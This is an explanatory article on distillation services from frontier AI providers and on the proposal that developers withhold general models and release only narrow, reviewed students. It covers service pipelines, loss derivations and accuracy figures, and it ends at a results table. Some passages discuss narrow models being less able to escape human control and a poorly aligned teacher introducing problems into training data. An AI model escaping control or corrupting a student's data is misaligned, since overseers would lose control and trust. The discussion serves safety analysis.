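# Distillation services from frontier AI providers

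## Distillation and the proposal to release only narrow models

Distillation trains a small AI model (the student) on the behaviour of a larger one (the teacher). Small models are cheaper to run and answer faster, so a student that does one job nearly as well as its teacher can save its owner a good deal of money. Since October 2024, several companies that build or host frontier models (the most capable models of their day) have sold distillation as a service. The customer supplies prompts, the provider's large model answers them, and the provider trains a small model on the answers.

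Before commercial distillation services appeared, people concerned about the safety of advanced AI had described a scheme in which a developer keeps its general model in-house and releases only narrow models trained with the general model's help. The commercial services resemble this scheme in form, but they may have the opposite effect by giving many more people the abilities of frontier models. The effect depends on what the provider keeps, what it sells and to whom.

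### Teacher and student at a support desk

Suppose a software firm receives several thousand support tickets a day and wants to send each one to the right team, such as billing, outages, passwords or refunds. It sends each ticket, with a short instruction, to a large general model over an API, which lets one company's software send text to another's computers and get an answer back. The model nearly always picks the right team, but for every ticket the firm pays to use a model that can also debug code and discuss Roman history, abilities the task doesn't require.

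The firm saves five thousand tickets with the labels the large model gave them. It then picks a base model, which here is a small model that a developer has already trained on a broad range of text. The base model reads English adequately but sorts tickets badly. The firm then fine-tunes this model, which means training it further on the saved tickets and labels. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that make up a trained model, so that its label for each ticket moves closer to the teacher's. The fine-tuned model is the student, and the firm can now stop paying to use the teacher for sorting tickets.

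The student learns from text the teacher wrote, so a provider can sell distillation without releasing the weights of the teacher, its most valuable model. Anyone with a copy of the student's weights can run the student on any suitable machine, for any purpose. A firm that never receives a copy is only renting access to the student.

The student also does not start out narrow. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark observe in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) that today's domain-specific models are "typically general foundation models fine-tuned on a particular task", with only a few exceptions built from scratch. The ticket sorter therefore starts with whatever its base model knew about code and Rome, and no step in the procedure is designed to remove that knowledge. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes the goal of distillation as a student "as performant as the teacher for a specific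 use-case" (*Amazon Bedrock Model Distillation is now generally available*, 2025). That goal does not cover what the student can do outside the use case.

### What a distillation service adds

Before late 2024, the firm had to do all of this by hand. OpenAI's *Model Distillation in the API* (2024) described this as a "multi-step, error-prone process" in which developers generated a dataset with one tool, fine-tuned with another, measured the result with a third, and then repeated the steps because the first student is rarely good enough. OpenAI connected these steps. With a single setting in its ordinary requests, the firm could now have OpenAI keep each prompt and answer as a "stored completion", so that the labels it was already buying accumulated as training data. The existing fine-tuning service could read the stored completions directly, and a testing tool, Evals, scored the small model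 before and after training. OpenAI advised customers to write the test first and use it at the end to decide whether the student was fit to deploy.

The independent developer Simon Willison, who attended the launch event, called the product "more of a usability enhancement and minor rebranding" of fine-tuning features that OpenAI already sold (*OpenAI DevDay*, 2024). That seems right as a description of the technology, but the new tools handle the two tasks that Willison had found difficult in fine-tuning, which were gathering good examples and building reliable automated tests. Willison had once tried to fine-tune GPT-3 to tag blog posts and gave up after disappointing results. Willison also noticed a commercial motive, since a prompt written for one company's model usually works on a rival's with few changes, whereas a fine-tuned model ties the customer to the platform that hosts it.

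Amazon automated more of the work with its service on Bedrock, a platform that offers models from several developers. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Model Distillation is now available in preview* (2024), Bedrock collects the teacher's answers, trains and evaluates the student, and hosts the finished model. It may also enlarge the dataset by writing prompts similar to the customer's, or use the customer's own question-and-answer pairs as "golden examples" when it generates new answers. A support desk with only a few hundred good tickets could therefore still train a student, though Bedrock would have generated part of the training data.

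OpenAI launched its distillation product on 1 October 2024. Amazon released a preview of its own on 3 December 2024 and made it generally available on 1 May 2025. Google and Microsoft have also sold distillation services. In 2026, OpenAI began closing its self-serve fine-tuning.

### Drexler's alternative to the general agent

The safety proposal grew out of the work of K. Eric Drexler at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Much of the writing on AI risk in the 2010s pictured advanced AI as a single agent that pursues goals in the world and rewrites itself to become more capable. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that people could get the benefits of advanced AI without building such an agent. In Drexler's account, AI research consists of tasks that AI can take over piece by piece, as it can other work. A sufficiently automated research process could produce a system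 for any job that people want done. Society could then have general ability in the form of a growing collection of services, including the development of new services. Drexler named this arrangement Comprehensive AI Services. In a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said that agents in this picture "are not central, they are products".

The proposal depends heavily on separating a system's development from its use. A translation service, Drexler's favourite example, does not need to contain the machinery that built it. The developer can use enormous amounts of computation and data during development and still produce a stable product that does one thing. Because the product is stable, engineers can test it before release.

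Drexler also expected such products to stay narrow, because optimising a system for one task limits what else it can do, just as a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers. Abilities outside the task use memory and computing time, so a developer who penalises that use will remove them. In Drexler's words, "an efficient text-translation system will never plan a vehicle path". Drexler listed model distillation among the ways to constrain an AI system without understanding its internals, as a means of limiting how much information the system holds.

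This part of the argument has held up only in part. It assumes that giving a model off-task abilities takes extra resources, but a student fine-tuned from a general base model already has them, and removing them takes effort. Four years after the report, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler conceded having envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, whereas one general language model turned out to translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Developers then specialise it by fine-tuning and prompting. Drexler summarised this as "Generality facilitates specialization". That fits distillation well as a way of making specialised models, but it fits the original forecast less well because companies went on to deploy the general models themselves.

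### The in-house scheme

*Reframing Superintelligence* does not propose withholding the general model. Drexler expected the capacity for AI research to spread widely, and held that the services model would work under either strong or weak centralisation. The in-house scheme is narrower and favours centralisation, since the developer keeps the general teacher and releases only narrow students.

An early relative of it appears in Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*. The initials stand for minimum description length, a measure of how compactly one can specify a system. Drexler imagined an AI capable of rewriting AI systems, and wrote the operation as

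Improve(initial-AI, initial-AI, metric(tasks, min-MDL)) → MDL-distilled-AI

Here the first term is the system that does the rewriting, the second is the system it rewrites, and the third is the score to optimise. The score rewards a system for being as small as possible while still able to learn a broad set of tasks. The process drops vocabulary, history and chemistry because they take up room and a teacher can supply them later. It also drops detailed plans for acting on the world, leaving a nearly empty learner. Developers then teach separate copies limited, audited bodies of knowledge, producing a theorem prover from one and an aircraft designer from another. They can use a further round of distillation to remove the ability to learn.

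"Distillation" refers to very different processes in Drexler's proposal and in commercial services. Drexler's procedure first removes a system's existing knowledge and then trains it on one subject, so the resulting specialist has no knowledge of anything else. A commercial service starts with a small model that already has broad general knowledge and trains it further for a particular task.

The in-house scheme in its simple modern form comes from a reader's comment on the abstract of *TinyStories*, which Mini (2023) posted to the discussion forum LessWrong. The commenter imagined a company that wants to keep its strong AI private. A user sends the company a task specification. The company has the strong AI write a custom dataset, trains a small model on it, and runs safety checks on both. The user then receives the small model's code and weights, but never gets access to the strong AI.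 Under this scheme, the support desk would describe its teams and products to the developer instead of sending its tickets to the large model. The developer's model would invent and label tickets, the developer would inspect them, and the firm would receive the small model that sorts its tickets.

*TinyStories* gives the proposal some technical support. It describes very small models trained only on short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in the vocabulary of a three- or four-year-old. Models with under 10 million parameters (weights) produced fluent stories several paragraphs long, while models of around 125 million parameters trained on broader text, such as the smallest GPT-2, could rarely produce more than a few words of coherent English. The *TinyStories* models were not built on a general base model, so they are closer to Drexler's specialists than to anything a customer gets by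 fine-tuning.

### Why narrow models might be safer

Michaud and colleagues collect the usual reasons for thinking narrow models are safer. A narrow model may lack dangerous capabilities, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers may find it easier to understand how it works internally, or to prove things about it. It is also unlikely to escape human control, because acting independently in the world takes many different skills. Partnership on AI's *Model Deployment Guidance*, a set of recommendations for companies that build general models, likewise puts "specialized narrow purpose" models in a category with "a lower potential for harm across contexts". Someone who steals a narrow model also gets only its narrow abilities.

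The commenter on *TinyStories* also argued that making one small model for one stated purpose is a "relatively bounded, supervisable task". Supervisors have a finite dataset to read and a list of behaviours to test, whereas a developer that opens its general model to the public has to watch an unlimited variety of conversations as they happen. The commenter claimed only that the scheme is potentially safer than API access, and only where the strong model is quite strong and not well aligned, meaning that its behaviour does not reliably match what its developers intend. But the same poorly aligned model writes the training data, so the scheme depends on the checks catching any problems it introduces.

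Some narrow skills may be practical to learn only as part of broader training, which is a reason to train a general model first and then distill narrow ones from it, even if narrow models are safer. Michaud and colleagues found some support for this in a small experiment. They trained networks to say whether the number of ones in certain positions of a string of bits was odd or even. The hard task covered sixteen positions, and four easy tasks covered four positions each. When the training data mixed easy and hard tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard one within two billion examples. When the data contained only the hard task, none of the 40 did. The successful networks probably solved the small problems first and then combined the answers. The researchers call the task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars work without being trained on internet text. The result does not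 prove that a narrow task such as sorting tickets requires a frontier model.

Some objections apply however narrow the released models are. Drexler warned that AI services could empower bad actors, and *Reframing Superintelligence* includes computer hacking and military strategy among its examples of services, which are narrow but can be harmful. Drexler's earlier report raised the possibility that someone could assemble safe components into a risky whole. The proposal also leaves the general model in the hands of the developer alone, and does nothing about what the developer might do with it or about accidents inside the company.

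Critics of AI regulation have objected to the same logic for political reasons. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argued that no one can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, just as no one can for a computer or a pen, so preventing misuse would mean barring people from using the model directly and confining them to a controlled, narrow interface. Its example of a narrow interface was ChatGPT, which limits how people can use a general model, whereas under the in-house scheme the customer receives a model that is itself narrow.

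### Four tests for a product

The safety case for the in-house scheme needs several things to be true at once. Each supplies a question to ask of any service on the market:

1. Does the developer withhold the teacher from customers?
2. Does the student lack abilities outside its task?
3. Does the developer choose or review the tasks?
4. Do students replace general models in deployment, or merely join them?

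Withholding the teacher is the easiest requirement to check. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes deploying a system, internally or for outside customers, from releasing a model for others to study, modify or build on. It uses "fully closed" only for models that stay inside the company for research and development. The proposal requires a fully closed teacher. A teacher with secret weights that any customer can query over an API does not meet this requirement, because a person who wants a dangerous answer will ask the teacher instead of the student.

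Drexler thought that a translation system could hold vast knowledge of the world and still be safe, so long as it only ever translated. That standard may be enough for a model that stays on the provider's servers, behind an interface that accepts tickets and returns labels. It is too weak when the customer holds the weights, because the customer can remove the interface and retrain the model. In that case, the student model must lack abilities outside its task, not just leave them unused.

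Review guards against student models that are narrow but harmful. A developer could approve the task, read the training data, or test the finished model. The comment on *TinyStories* asked for the last two. Screening a customer's prompts for banned content is a more limited review than deciding which student models should exist, and it misses any data the service generates afterwards.

Whether a student model replaces a general one depends on what customers do outside the distillation contract. If the support desk moves its tickets to a student while its staff keep using a general model for everything else, the firm saves money but the general model is as widely available as before. Establishing replacement therefore requires evidence about what customers stop using, which inspecting the student cannot provide.

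The tests are not equally important. A service that sells the teacher model openly has lost most of the protection against misuse, even if its student models are well confined to their tasks. Confining the students would still have some value, for instance in making a business tool more predictable.

### Two senses of wider access

The competing interpretation is that distillation services widen access to what frontier models can do. They can do this in two ways. First, more people can afford an ability that was already for sale. The support desk, for example, used to run the large model only on urgent tickets, but with a student it can sort all of them. Second, an ability can reach people who could not otherwise obtain it at any price, because the provider does not serve their country, has closed their account, or has never sold the teacher to anyone. People with a copy of a capable student's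 weights can get around all of these barriers.

Businesses mostly want cheaper access from distillation services, and cheaper access affects safety modestly. It can still enable some abuses, such as mass fraud, that are worthwhile only when each message costs almost nothing. Access that users did not have before is a more serious safety concern because it can bypass a deliberate restriction.

If a developer following the in-house scheme has fully withheld the teacher, every student it releases gives people some ability they had no other way to get. The scheme's defenders accept this as long as the developer releases the ability in small pieces that it has examined. A service can therefore widen access and still follow the scheme, provided it passes the tests of confinement and review. But when the teacher is already on sale to the same customer, a student that stays on the provider's servers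 mainly makes an existing ability cheaper.

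## How a distillation job turns prompts into a trained student

Distillation services differ in where the prompts come from, how much text the provider adds, and whether the student trains on the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers. These choices affect what the student can learn and how much of the training data anyone can check. The in-house scheme relies on such checks.

### OpenAI: saving answers the customer already buys

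OpenAI told customers to begin with a test, and its *Working with evals* includes one that would almost suit the support desk. The model sorts IT tickets as "Hardware", "Software" or "Other", and the grader accepts an answer only if it exactly matches a human-written label. For example, "My monitor won't turn on!" is Hardware, and "Best restaurants in Cleveland?" is Other. The customer runs both the large model and the untrained small model through the test. The gap between their scores is roughly the most the small model can gain from distillation.

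The customer then collects stored completions by adding a "store" flag to its requests, which OpenAI promised would not slow the answers down. Customers could attach metadata tags, such as a department or project name, to find records later. OpenAI's *Model distillation* guide gave a 30-day retention period and suggested keeping sensitive completions in a separate project with limited access. OpenAI always treats the flag as "false" for customers under its Zero Data Retention terms, so they would have to save the answers on their own machines.

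OpenAI's *Leveraging model distillation to fine-tune a model* (2024) walks through a job that trains a model to guess a grape variety from a review of a French wine. The developer sent 500 reviews to both GPT-4o, the teacher, and GPT-4o mini, the student, and stored every answer under the tag "wine-distillation". On the stored-completions page, the developer filtered by that tag and by model to select only GPT-4o's answers. Without the model filter, the student would have trained partly on its own earlier guesses. The developer then clicked "Distill", which turned the selected records into a training file and opened a fine-tuning job with GPT-4o mini as the base model and the default settings.

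The developer then ran the teacher, the untrained small model and the student on 300 reviews. The recipe describes these as a different subset, but its code draws them from the full pool without removing the 500 training reviews, so a few may appear in both. The overlap is unlikely to change the result much, but a customer with only a few hundred tickets in total should set the test tickets aside before training.

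OpenAI's guide estimated that a few hundred samples might be enough and that thousands of more varied ones could work better. Its later fine-tuning guide set the technical minimum at 10 examples and advised starting with 50 good ones. If those made no difference, OpenAI advised rethinking the task or the prompt before adding data. The process in this later guide doesn't use a Distill button. Customers capture the large model's answers however is convenient, keep those that meet their criteria, and upload the file. In a forum thread titled *Did the model distillation feature disapper from openai platform?*, users reported that the button had disappeared from their dashboards, and one complained that they couldn't download the logged examples as a file.

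OpenAI is closing most of this pipeline. It has scheduled the Evals tool to shut down on 30 November 2026, and customers who still have access to fine-tuning can start new jobs only until 6 January 2027.

Microsoft offered the same combination of stored completions, evaluation and fine-tuning for OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. It required at least 10 stored completions, recommended hundreds to thousands, and capped storage at 10 GB. Customers could read and filter individual completions but could not open or download the training file that Azure built from them. In February 2025 Microsoft added a way to list, retag and delete completions through code, announced in *Code First Distillation with Stored Completions in Azure OpenAI Service* (Rouzbahman, 2025). Microsoft also put more emphasis on cleaning the data before training. In its example, a company uses GPT-4o to judge whether news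 articles are positive, negative or neutral. Some articles contain only a link, so GPT-4o gives no verdict. About 98% of the answers pass a check for the three words, and the company trains its student only on those.

### Amazon Bedrock: logs, examples and invented prompts

On Bedrock, the support desk can upload a file of prompts or have the service use its past traffic. According to AWS's *Prepare your training datasets for distillation*, each line of an uploaded file holds one prompt, with an optional instruction about the model's role and an optional sample answer. If Bedrock uses these answers as golden examples for the teacher, the student learns to answer as the teacher does when given those examples, although the student won't receive them once deployed.

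The other starting point is the desk's invocation logs, Bedrock's records of past prompts and answers. The desk has to switch logging on beforehand. It can tag each request with up to 16 labels, such as "project: CustomerService" or "priority: High", and later select records with them. Bedrock can then use the logs in two ways, which AWS, in *Customize a model with distillation in Amazon Bedrock*, describes:

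- **Prompts only.** Bedrock discards the logged answers and has the teacher write new ones. The prompts may come from any model's log, so a desk that has been using a cheap model can have a better one answer its old tickets. Bedrock may also add synthetic data.
- **Prompts and answers.** Bedrock trains the student directly on the logged answers. They must come from the same model that the desk has picked as the teacher, or Bedrock ignores them. It adds no synthetic data.

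Reusing answers is faster and cheaper, but AWS notes that it skips the data synthesis, which might have produced a better student. For both options, AWS strongly recommends at least 100 prompt-answer pairs in the logs and accepts at most 15,000.

Bedrock's data synthesis, which includes writing extra prompts, can enlarge the dataset to at most 15,000 pairs. The customer pays for the extra teacher calls. The technique is proprietary, and AWS tailors it to the use case. Since May 2025 AWS has also offered it for function calling, where the model outputs a command for other software, such as a weather lookup.

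If the desk uploads 300 tickets and Bedrock expands them to the limit, 98% of the training prompts will be synthetic, and someone who approved only the tickets won't have seen them.

AWS lets customers look at some of the rest. In *Amazon Bedrock Model Distillation が一般提供開始となりました*, the Japanese cloud company Classmethod tested the finished service and found that it leaves a sample of the training data in the customer's storage, which the preview version did not. Classmethod suggested using the sample to check for unintended training. A related procedure on SageMaker, Amazon's more hands-on machine-learning platform, exports 50 random samples, and AWS tells customers in *Amazon Nova distillation* to read them for relevance and coherence before training. Fifty samples will reveal a fault that affects a third of the data, but they will miss one that affects 1% of it about six times in ten (0.99^50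 ≈ 0.61).

Bedrock then splits the expanded dataset into training and validation sets, and fine-tunes the student only on the training set. The validation set comes from the same mixture of real and synthetic prompts and uses the teacher's answers as the standard, so a good validation score shows that the student agrees with the teacher on that mixture. The desk still needs real tickets labeled by people to find out whether the student sorts them correctly.

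### Google: training on the teacher's reasoning

Google's service for its own Gemini models takes prompts and nothing else. The customer supplies no answers, and Google recommends the service for companies that have many user queries but cannot afford to have people label them. The prompts can include earlier turns of a conversation, provided the last turn is the user's. Google Cloud's *Gemini Distillation Service* gave these limits in mid-2026:

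| Setting | Limit or range | Default, advice or consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | Up to 50,000, in a file of up to 1 GB | At least 1,000 recommended |
| Length of a prompt | Up to 8,000 tokens | Job stops if over 10% of prompts are longer |
| Teacher answers per prompt | 1 to 5 | 4 |
| Length of the teacher's output | Up to 24,000 tokens | Longer output loses its end |
| Epochs (passes through the data) | 1 to 100 | 4 |
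| Learning-rate multiplier | 0.25 to 4 | 1 |

A token is a word or piece of a word. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the student's weights. With the recommended minimum of 1,000 prompts and the default settings, the teacher writes 4,000 answers. If each answer becomes one training example, the student goes through 16,000 examples over the four epochs.

The service handles only text, with no images or function calls. It runs the teacher's sampling and the student's training as one step, so a customer who wants to try eight epochs instead of four must have the teacher answer every prompt again. At the end, Google registers the student along with 10 checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Checkpoints are useful because a student can improve at first and then start memorising its training examples. Google advises testing the student on prompts outside the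 training data and comparing it with the teacher and the base model it was trained from.

In this service, the student trains on the teacher's "raw thoughts" as well as its final answers. These thoughts are the reasoning trace that the teacher writes before each answer. Google contrasts this with ordinary fine-tuning, which uses only the final text. For an ambiguous ticket, the teacher might write in its trace that the customer mentions an outage, that the outage is over, and that the actual request concerns a double charge. A student that sees only the label "billing" has to learn that connection from many examples.

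Customers cannot get these traces through the ordinary Gemini API. Google offers "thought summaries" there, including for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the service's teacher in mid-2026. It charges for every token of the full reasoning but returns only the summary. The API can also return "thought signatures", encrypted versions of the reasoning that customers cannot read but their software passes back in the next turn of a conversation.

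This makes Google's service different in kind from the others. If the provider's terms allowed it, a customer with ordinary access to a large model could reproduce most of OpenAI's or Bedrock's pipeline by hand, as developers did before 2024, but could not do so with Gemini's raw thoughts, which Google otherwise withholds. Google is therefore selling some of the benefit of those thoughts, although customers receive it only through their students' behaviour. The outputs Google lists for a Gemini job do not include the teacher's answers or traces, so the customer apparently cannot review them.

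Google Cloud discloses more when the models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the weights. In Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, the teacher is GLM 5.2 and the students come from the Qwen and Gemma families. Google saves the full teacher-labelled dataset to the customer's own storage at the end of the job, so the customer can't read it until the student has finished training on it.

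Google previously offered training on reasoning for PaLM, the family of models that preceded Gemini. Google Cloud's *Tune and distill PaLM models* explains the method, called "distilling step-by-step". The customer supplied a few thousand inputs, and the teacher wrote labels for any that lacked them. The service prompted the teacher to explain its answers and extracted the explanations. The small model then trained on two tasks, predicting the label and writing the explanation. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newer service needs no special prompt and only has to keep the reasoning, which the model always writes because customers cannot switch its thinking off.

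### What passes from teacher to student

A language model computes a score for each possible output, turns the scores into probabilities, and normally draws an output from those probabilities. A distillation job can therefore train the student on the teacher's probabilities or only on the text drawn from them.

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean (2015) used the probabilities in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, the paper that gave the technique its name. If the model gives output i the score z_i, its probability is

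p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature. Ordinary probabilities have T = 1, and a higher temperature makes them more even. Hinton and colleagues trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities, which they called soft targets, by minimising

L_soft = −Σ_i p_i,teacher · log p_i,student

with both models at the same raised temperature. Where they knew the correct label, they added a second, more lightly weighted term that rewarded the student for giving it. (They also multiplied the soft term by T², because raising the temperature shrinks its effect on the weights by about that factor.)

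Soft targets help because the probabilities a teacher assigns to wrong answers are informative. Hinton and colleagues pointed out that an image classifier might give a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being a carrot. Training on these probabilities teaches the student something about which things resemble each other. The raised temperature makes the small probabilities large enough to affect training.

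Most commercial customers have only text. Suppose the teacher receives a prompt x and writes n answers, y_1 to y_n. Standard fine-tuning then minimises

L_text = −Σ_k log p_student(y_k | x)

The loss is small when the student gives high probability to the teacher's answers. log p_student(y | x) is a sum with one term per token, and each term depends on the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens.

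This looks like a cruder goal than matching probabilities, but on average it is the same one. Each y comes up with probability p_teacher(y | x), so the expected loss for one answer is

E[−log p_student(y | x)] = −Σ_y p_teacher(y | x) log p_student(y | x)

The right-hand side is the soft-target loss at T = 1. Adding and subtracting Σ_y p_teacher(y | x) log p_teacher(y | x) splits it into two parts:

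= Σ_y p_teacher(y | x) log [p_teacher(y | x) / p_student(y | x)] − Σ_y p_teacher(y | x) log p_teacher(y | x)

= KL(p_teacher || p_student) + H(p_teacher)

The KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and it is zero only when they match. The entropy H measures how uncertain the teacher is. H does not depend on the student's weights, so minimising the expected loss on sampled text means minimising the KL divergence. With n answers, the expected total loss is n times as large, but the same student minimises it.

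Training on sampled text therefore moves the student toward the same target as training on the teacher's full probabilities, but with more noise. If a provider withholds those probabilities, copying the teacher becomes less efficient, but a copier with enough samples and a large enough student can still eventually reach the same result.

A reasoning trace fits into the same formula. If the teacher writes a trace r and then an answer a, the loss for the pair is

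−log p_student(r | x) − log p_student(a | x, r)

Google does not publish the loss it uses, but with ordinary fine-tuning on traces and answers, the student would learn to produce the reasoning, and then the answer given that reasoning. A ticket label gives the student perhaps one or two tokens to learn from, while a trace may give it hundreds.

### One ticket and three labels

Suppose a ticket reads "Your site went down while I was paying, and now I've been charged twice." The teacher gives "billing" a probability of 0.7, "outages" 0.2 and "refunds" 0.1. The untrained student gives each label a probability of one third.

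Each training step raises or lowers the student's score for each label in proportion to the difference between the label's target and the student's current probability for it. The targets can be the teacher's full probabilities, such as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the teacher provides only one sampled label, the target is 1 for that label and 0 for the others. If it provides four samples, each label's target is the fraction of samples with that label.

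| What the student receives | Push on "billing" | Push on "outages" | Push on "refunds" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | +0.37 | −0.13 | −0.23 |
| One sample: billing | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| One sample: outages | −0.33 | +0.67 | −0.33 |
| Four samples: three billing, one outages | +0.42 | −0.08 | −0.33 |

From the full probabilities, the student learns that "billing" is the best guess, "outages" is a serious alternative, and "refunds" is possible. A single sample gives it only one label. Seven times in ten that label is "billing", which is fine for routing the ticket but makes the student too confident. The other three times, the sample pushes the student towards the teacher's second or third most likely label. Over many draws the pushes average out to the top row of the table, as the derivation requires. For "billing", the average push is 0.7 × 0.67 − 0.3 × 0.33 = 0.37.

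Four samples, Google's default, give a rough approximation of the teacher's probabilities. The most likely result, at about 27%, is three "billing" and one "outages", which comes close to those probabilities. All four samples agree about 24% of the time, and then the student gets no sign that other answers were possible. "Refunds" doesn't appear 66% of the time. The typical error in the share of "billing" falls from 0.46 with one sample to 0.23 with four, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples.

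A real student learns from similar tickets together. If the desk has a thousand tickets much like this one and the teacher labels each once, about 700 will get "billing", 200 "outages" and 100 "refunds", and the student can learn these proportions from the whole group. More tickets and more answers per ticket both reduce the noise, and more tickets also show the student new wording. A desk with plenty of real tickets probably gains more from using all of them than from asking for five answers to each. Extra epochs do not reduce this noise, because they repeat the same sampled answers.

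The derivation assumes that the provider samples from the teacher's unaltered probabilities, but providers often alter them. For distillation on SageMaker, AWS recommends a temperature of 0.7 and a top_p of 0.9. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the teacher's most likely options, and top_p then keeps only the most likely options needed to reach 90% of the total. If each label is one token, these settings turn this ticket's probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 into about 0.86, 0.14 and 0. "Refunds" will therefore never appear as a training label for this ticket, however many samples are drawn. That may suit a support desk, because fewer training labels differ from the teacher's most likely one, but it would be less suitable if the desk wanted to use the student's uncertainty to send doubtful tickets to a person.

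Filtering also changes what the student learns to imitate. When the company in Microsoft's example removes answers without a verdict, it trains the student only on the teacher's answers that include one.

### Whether Google uses the teacher's probabilities

Google's diagram of the Gemini service shows the student learning from "responses, reasoning patterns, and distributions" in the training step. "Distributions" may mean the teacher's probabilities for each token, which would give the student a less noisy signal than sampled text. Google could easily use these probabilities, since it runs both models and would not have to show them to anyone.

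Google's text around the diagram lists the teacher's final answers and raw thoughts as the two things distillation uses. It never explains the word "distributions", so it doesn't support the claim that the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. The customer can set how many answers the teacher writes, but no setting concerns its probabilities. Drawing several answers per prompt is also a way to make up for not having the probabilities, though a service could reasonably do both.

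Google also used this vocabulary loosely in its earlier PaLM documentation, which is another reason to treat one word in a diagram as weak evidence. Google Cloud defined "response-based" distillation there as training on "the response probabilities of the teacher model", then classed distilling step-by-step as a form of it, although the procedure it described trains on labels and explanations.

Nothing indicates that the other services pass on probabilities either. OpenAI's training files contain the prompt, the answer and the definitions of any tools. Microsoft's example of a stored completion has an empty field for token probabilities. AWS describes fine-tuning on the teacher's responses. All of these services appear to train on text, though Google's may do something more.

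### Where jobs go wrong

A student matches its teacher only on the kinds of prompts it trained on. The loss is an average over the prompts in the dataset, so a type of ticket that never appears there contributes nothing to it. If the desk saves its tickets during a quiet month, the student will train on few outage reports and may do badly when the site goes down and thousands arrive at once. A test set from the same month will not reveal the problem, because it will also contain few outage reports. OpenAI kept stored completions for only 30 days, which made such gaps more likely for customers who relied on them alone. Google advises customers to cover the edge cases and the range of lengths they expect in real traffic.

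The student also copies the teacher's mistakes. In OpenAI's wine recipe, GPT-4o named the wrong grape for 91 of the 500 reviews. The developer filtered the stored completions only by model and tag, so the student trained on all 91 errors. The developer had the correct labels and could easily have dropped the errors or trained on the labels instead. Most customers cannot do this, since a lack of labels is one of the main reasons to use a teacher.

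Random mistakes do limited harm because correct answers to similar prompts outweigh them, but systematic mistakes are worse. If the teacher always files complaints about gift cards under "refunds" when the desk wants them under "billing", all four sampled answers will agree, and more data will only reinforce the wrong label in the student. Simple filters do not catch this. Microsoft's check, for example, only confirms that an answer contains a verdict, right or wrong. If the desk scores its student against the teacher's labels, every copied error will count as correct. The ticket test in *Working with evals* avoids this by using labels written by people.

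Google cuts off the teacher's output at 24,000 tokens, which leaves some training answers incomplete, and warns that this may affect the student. If the limit covers the reasoning as well as the answer, long reasoning could use all the tokens, and the student would train on reasoning that reaches no conclusion. The hardest prompts tend to produce the longest reasoning, so this would mostly affect the prompts for which the customer most needs the teacher. A company distilling a model for customer support is unlikely to reach the limit, but one distilling difficult mathematics or code could.

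On Bedrock, the customer sets the maximum length of the teacher's new answers, but answers reused from logs keep the limit that applied when the teacher wrote them. In the sample log record that AWS publishes to show its tagging format, the answer stops mid-sentence because it reached a 300-token limit. A customer who reused a log full of such records would teach the student to stop mid-sentence too.

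Finally, distillation may help little if the student already does the task well. In *Build faster, more cost-efficient, highly accurate models with Amazon Bedrock Model Distillation*, AWS recommends using the small model as it is in that case. Google Cloud warns that gains are smaller when the student is already close to the teacher, and on short lookup tasks where the reasoning trace adds nothing. Ticket sorting may well be one of those tasks.

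In these cases distillation can even do harm. Suppose the student already gives the double-charge ticket the same probabilities as the teacher: 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Training on the full probabilities would not change the student. But if the one sampled label is "refunds", the training step pushes that label up by 0.9 and "billing" down by 0.7. Across a large dataset these pushes mostly cancel, but with a few hundred examples and many epochs they may not. The baseline test is the cheapest protection, because it lets the desk compare the two models before paying for any training.

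## Measured accuracy, speed and cost

On narrow tasks, a student can perform almost as well as its teacher after training on a few hundred examples. Most of the evidence comes from the companies that sell distillation, and they often leave out numbers buyers would want, such as how well the small model did before training. Costs are easier to check because prices are public. At late-2026 prices, the savings from replacing a frontier model with a student can cover the training cost within days, but they may never cover it if a new small model could do the job untrained.

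### OpenAI's wine test

In a recipe published in October 2024, OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini to identify grape varieties from wine reviews, using GPT-4o's answers to 500 reviews. It tested the models on 300 reviews and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the grape variety in the dataset. GPT-4o got 239 right (79.67%). GPT-4o mini got 194 right (64.67%) before this training and 238 (79.33%) after it.

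The gain over the untrained model is too large to be chance. The near-tie with the teacher, GPT-4o, is less certain, because a sample of 300 reviews leaves a margin of about 4.5 points on either side of its score. The untrained GPT-4o mini had scored 69% on the first 500 reviews, so changing the reviews alone moved its score by more than four points.

OpenAI did not train a second student on the dataset's correct labels, which would have shown whether the teacher's answers were better or worse training material. It also did not test the untrained model with solved examples in the prompt. A few examples might have produced part of the 15-point gain without any training.

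The student was the slowest of the three models in the recipe's log. GPT-4o processed the 300 reviews in 20 seconds, the untrained GPT-4o mini in 27, and the student in 37. OpenAI sent many requests at once and ran each model only once, so server load could explain the difference. The recipe recommends smaller models for their speed, but these timings don't show that the student was faster.

### Function calling on Llama models

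In 2025, AWS tested distillation on function calling, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (405 billion parameters) as the teacher and Llama 3.2 3B (3 billion) as the student. AWS took the entertainment questions from BFCL v2, a public function-calling benchmark, and used about 200 examples for training and 200 for testing. The scoring checks whether the model named the right function and gave the function's parameters the right values and data types. "Simple" questions offer the model one function, while "multiple" questions typically offer two to four.

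| Category | Untrained student | Plain distillation | Distillation with AWS's synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.478 | 0.783 | 0.826 |
| Multiple | 0.586 | 0.742 | 0.828 |

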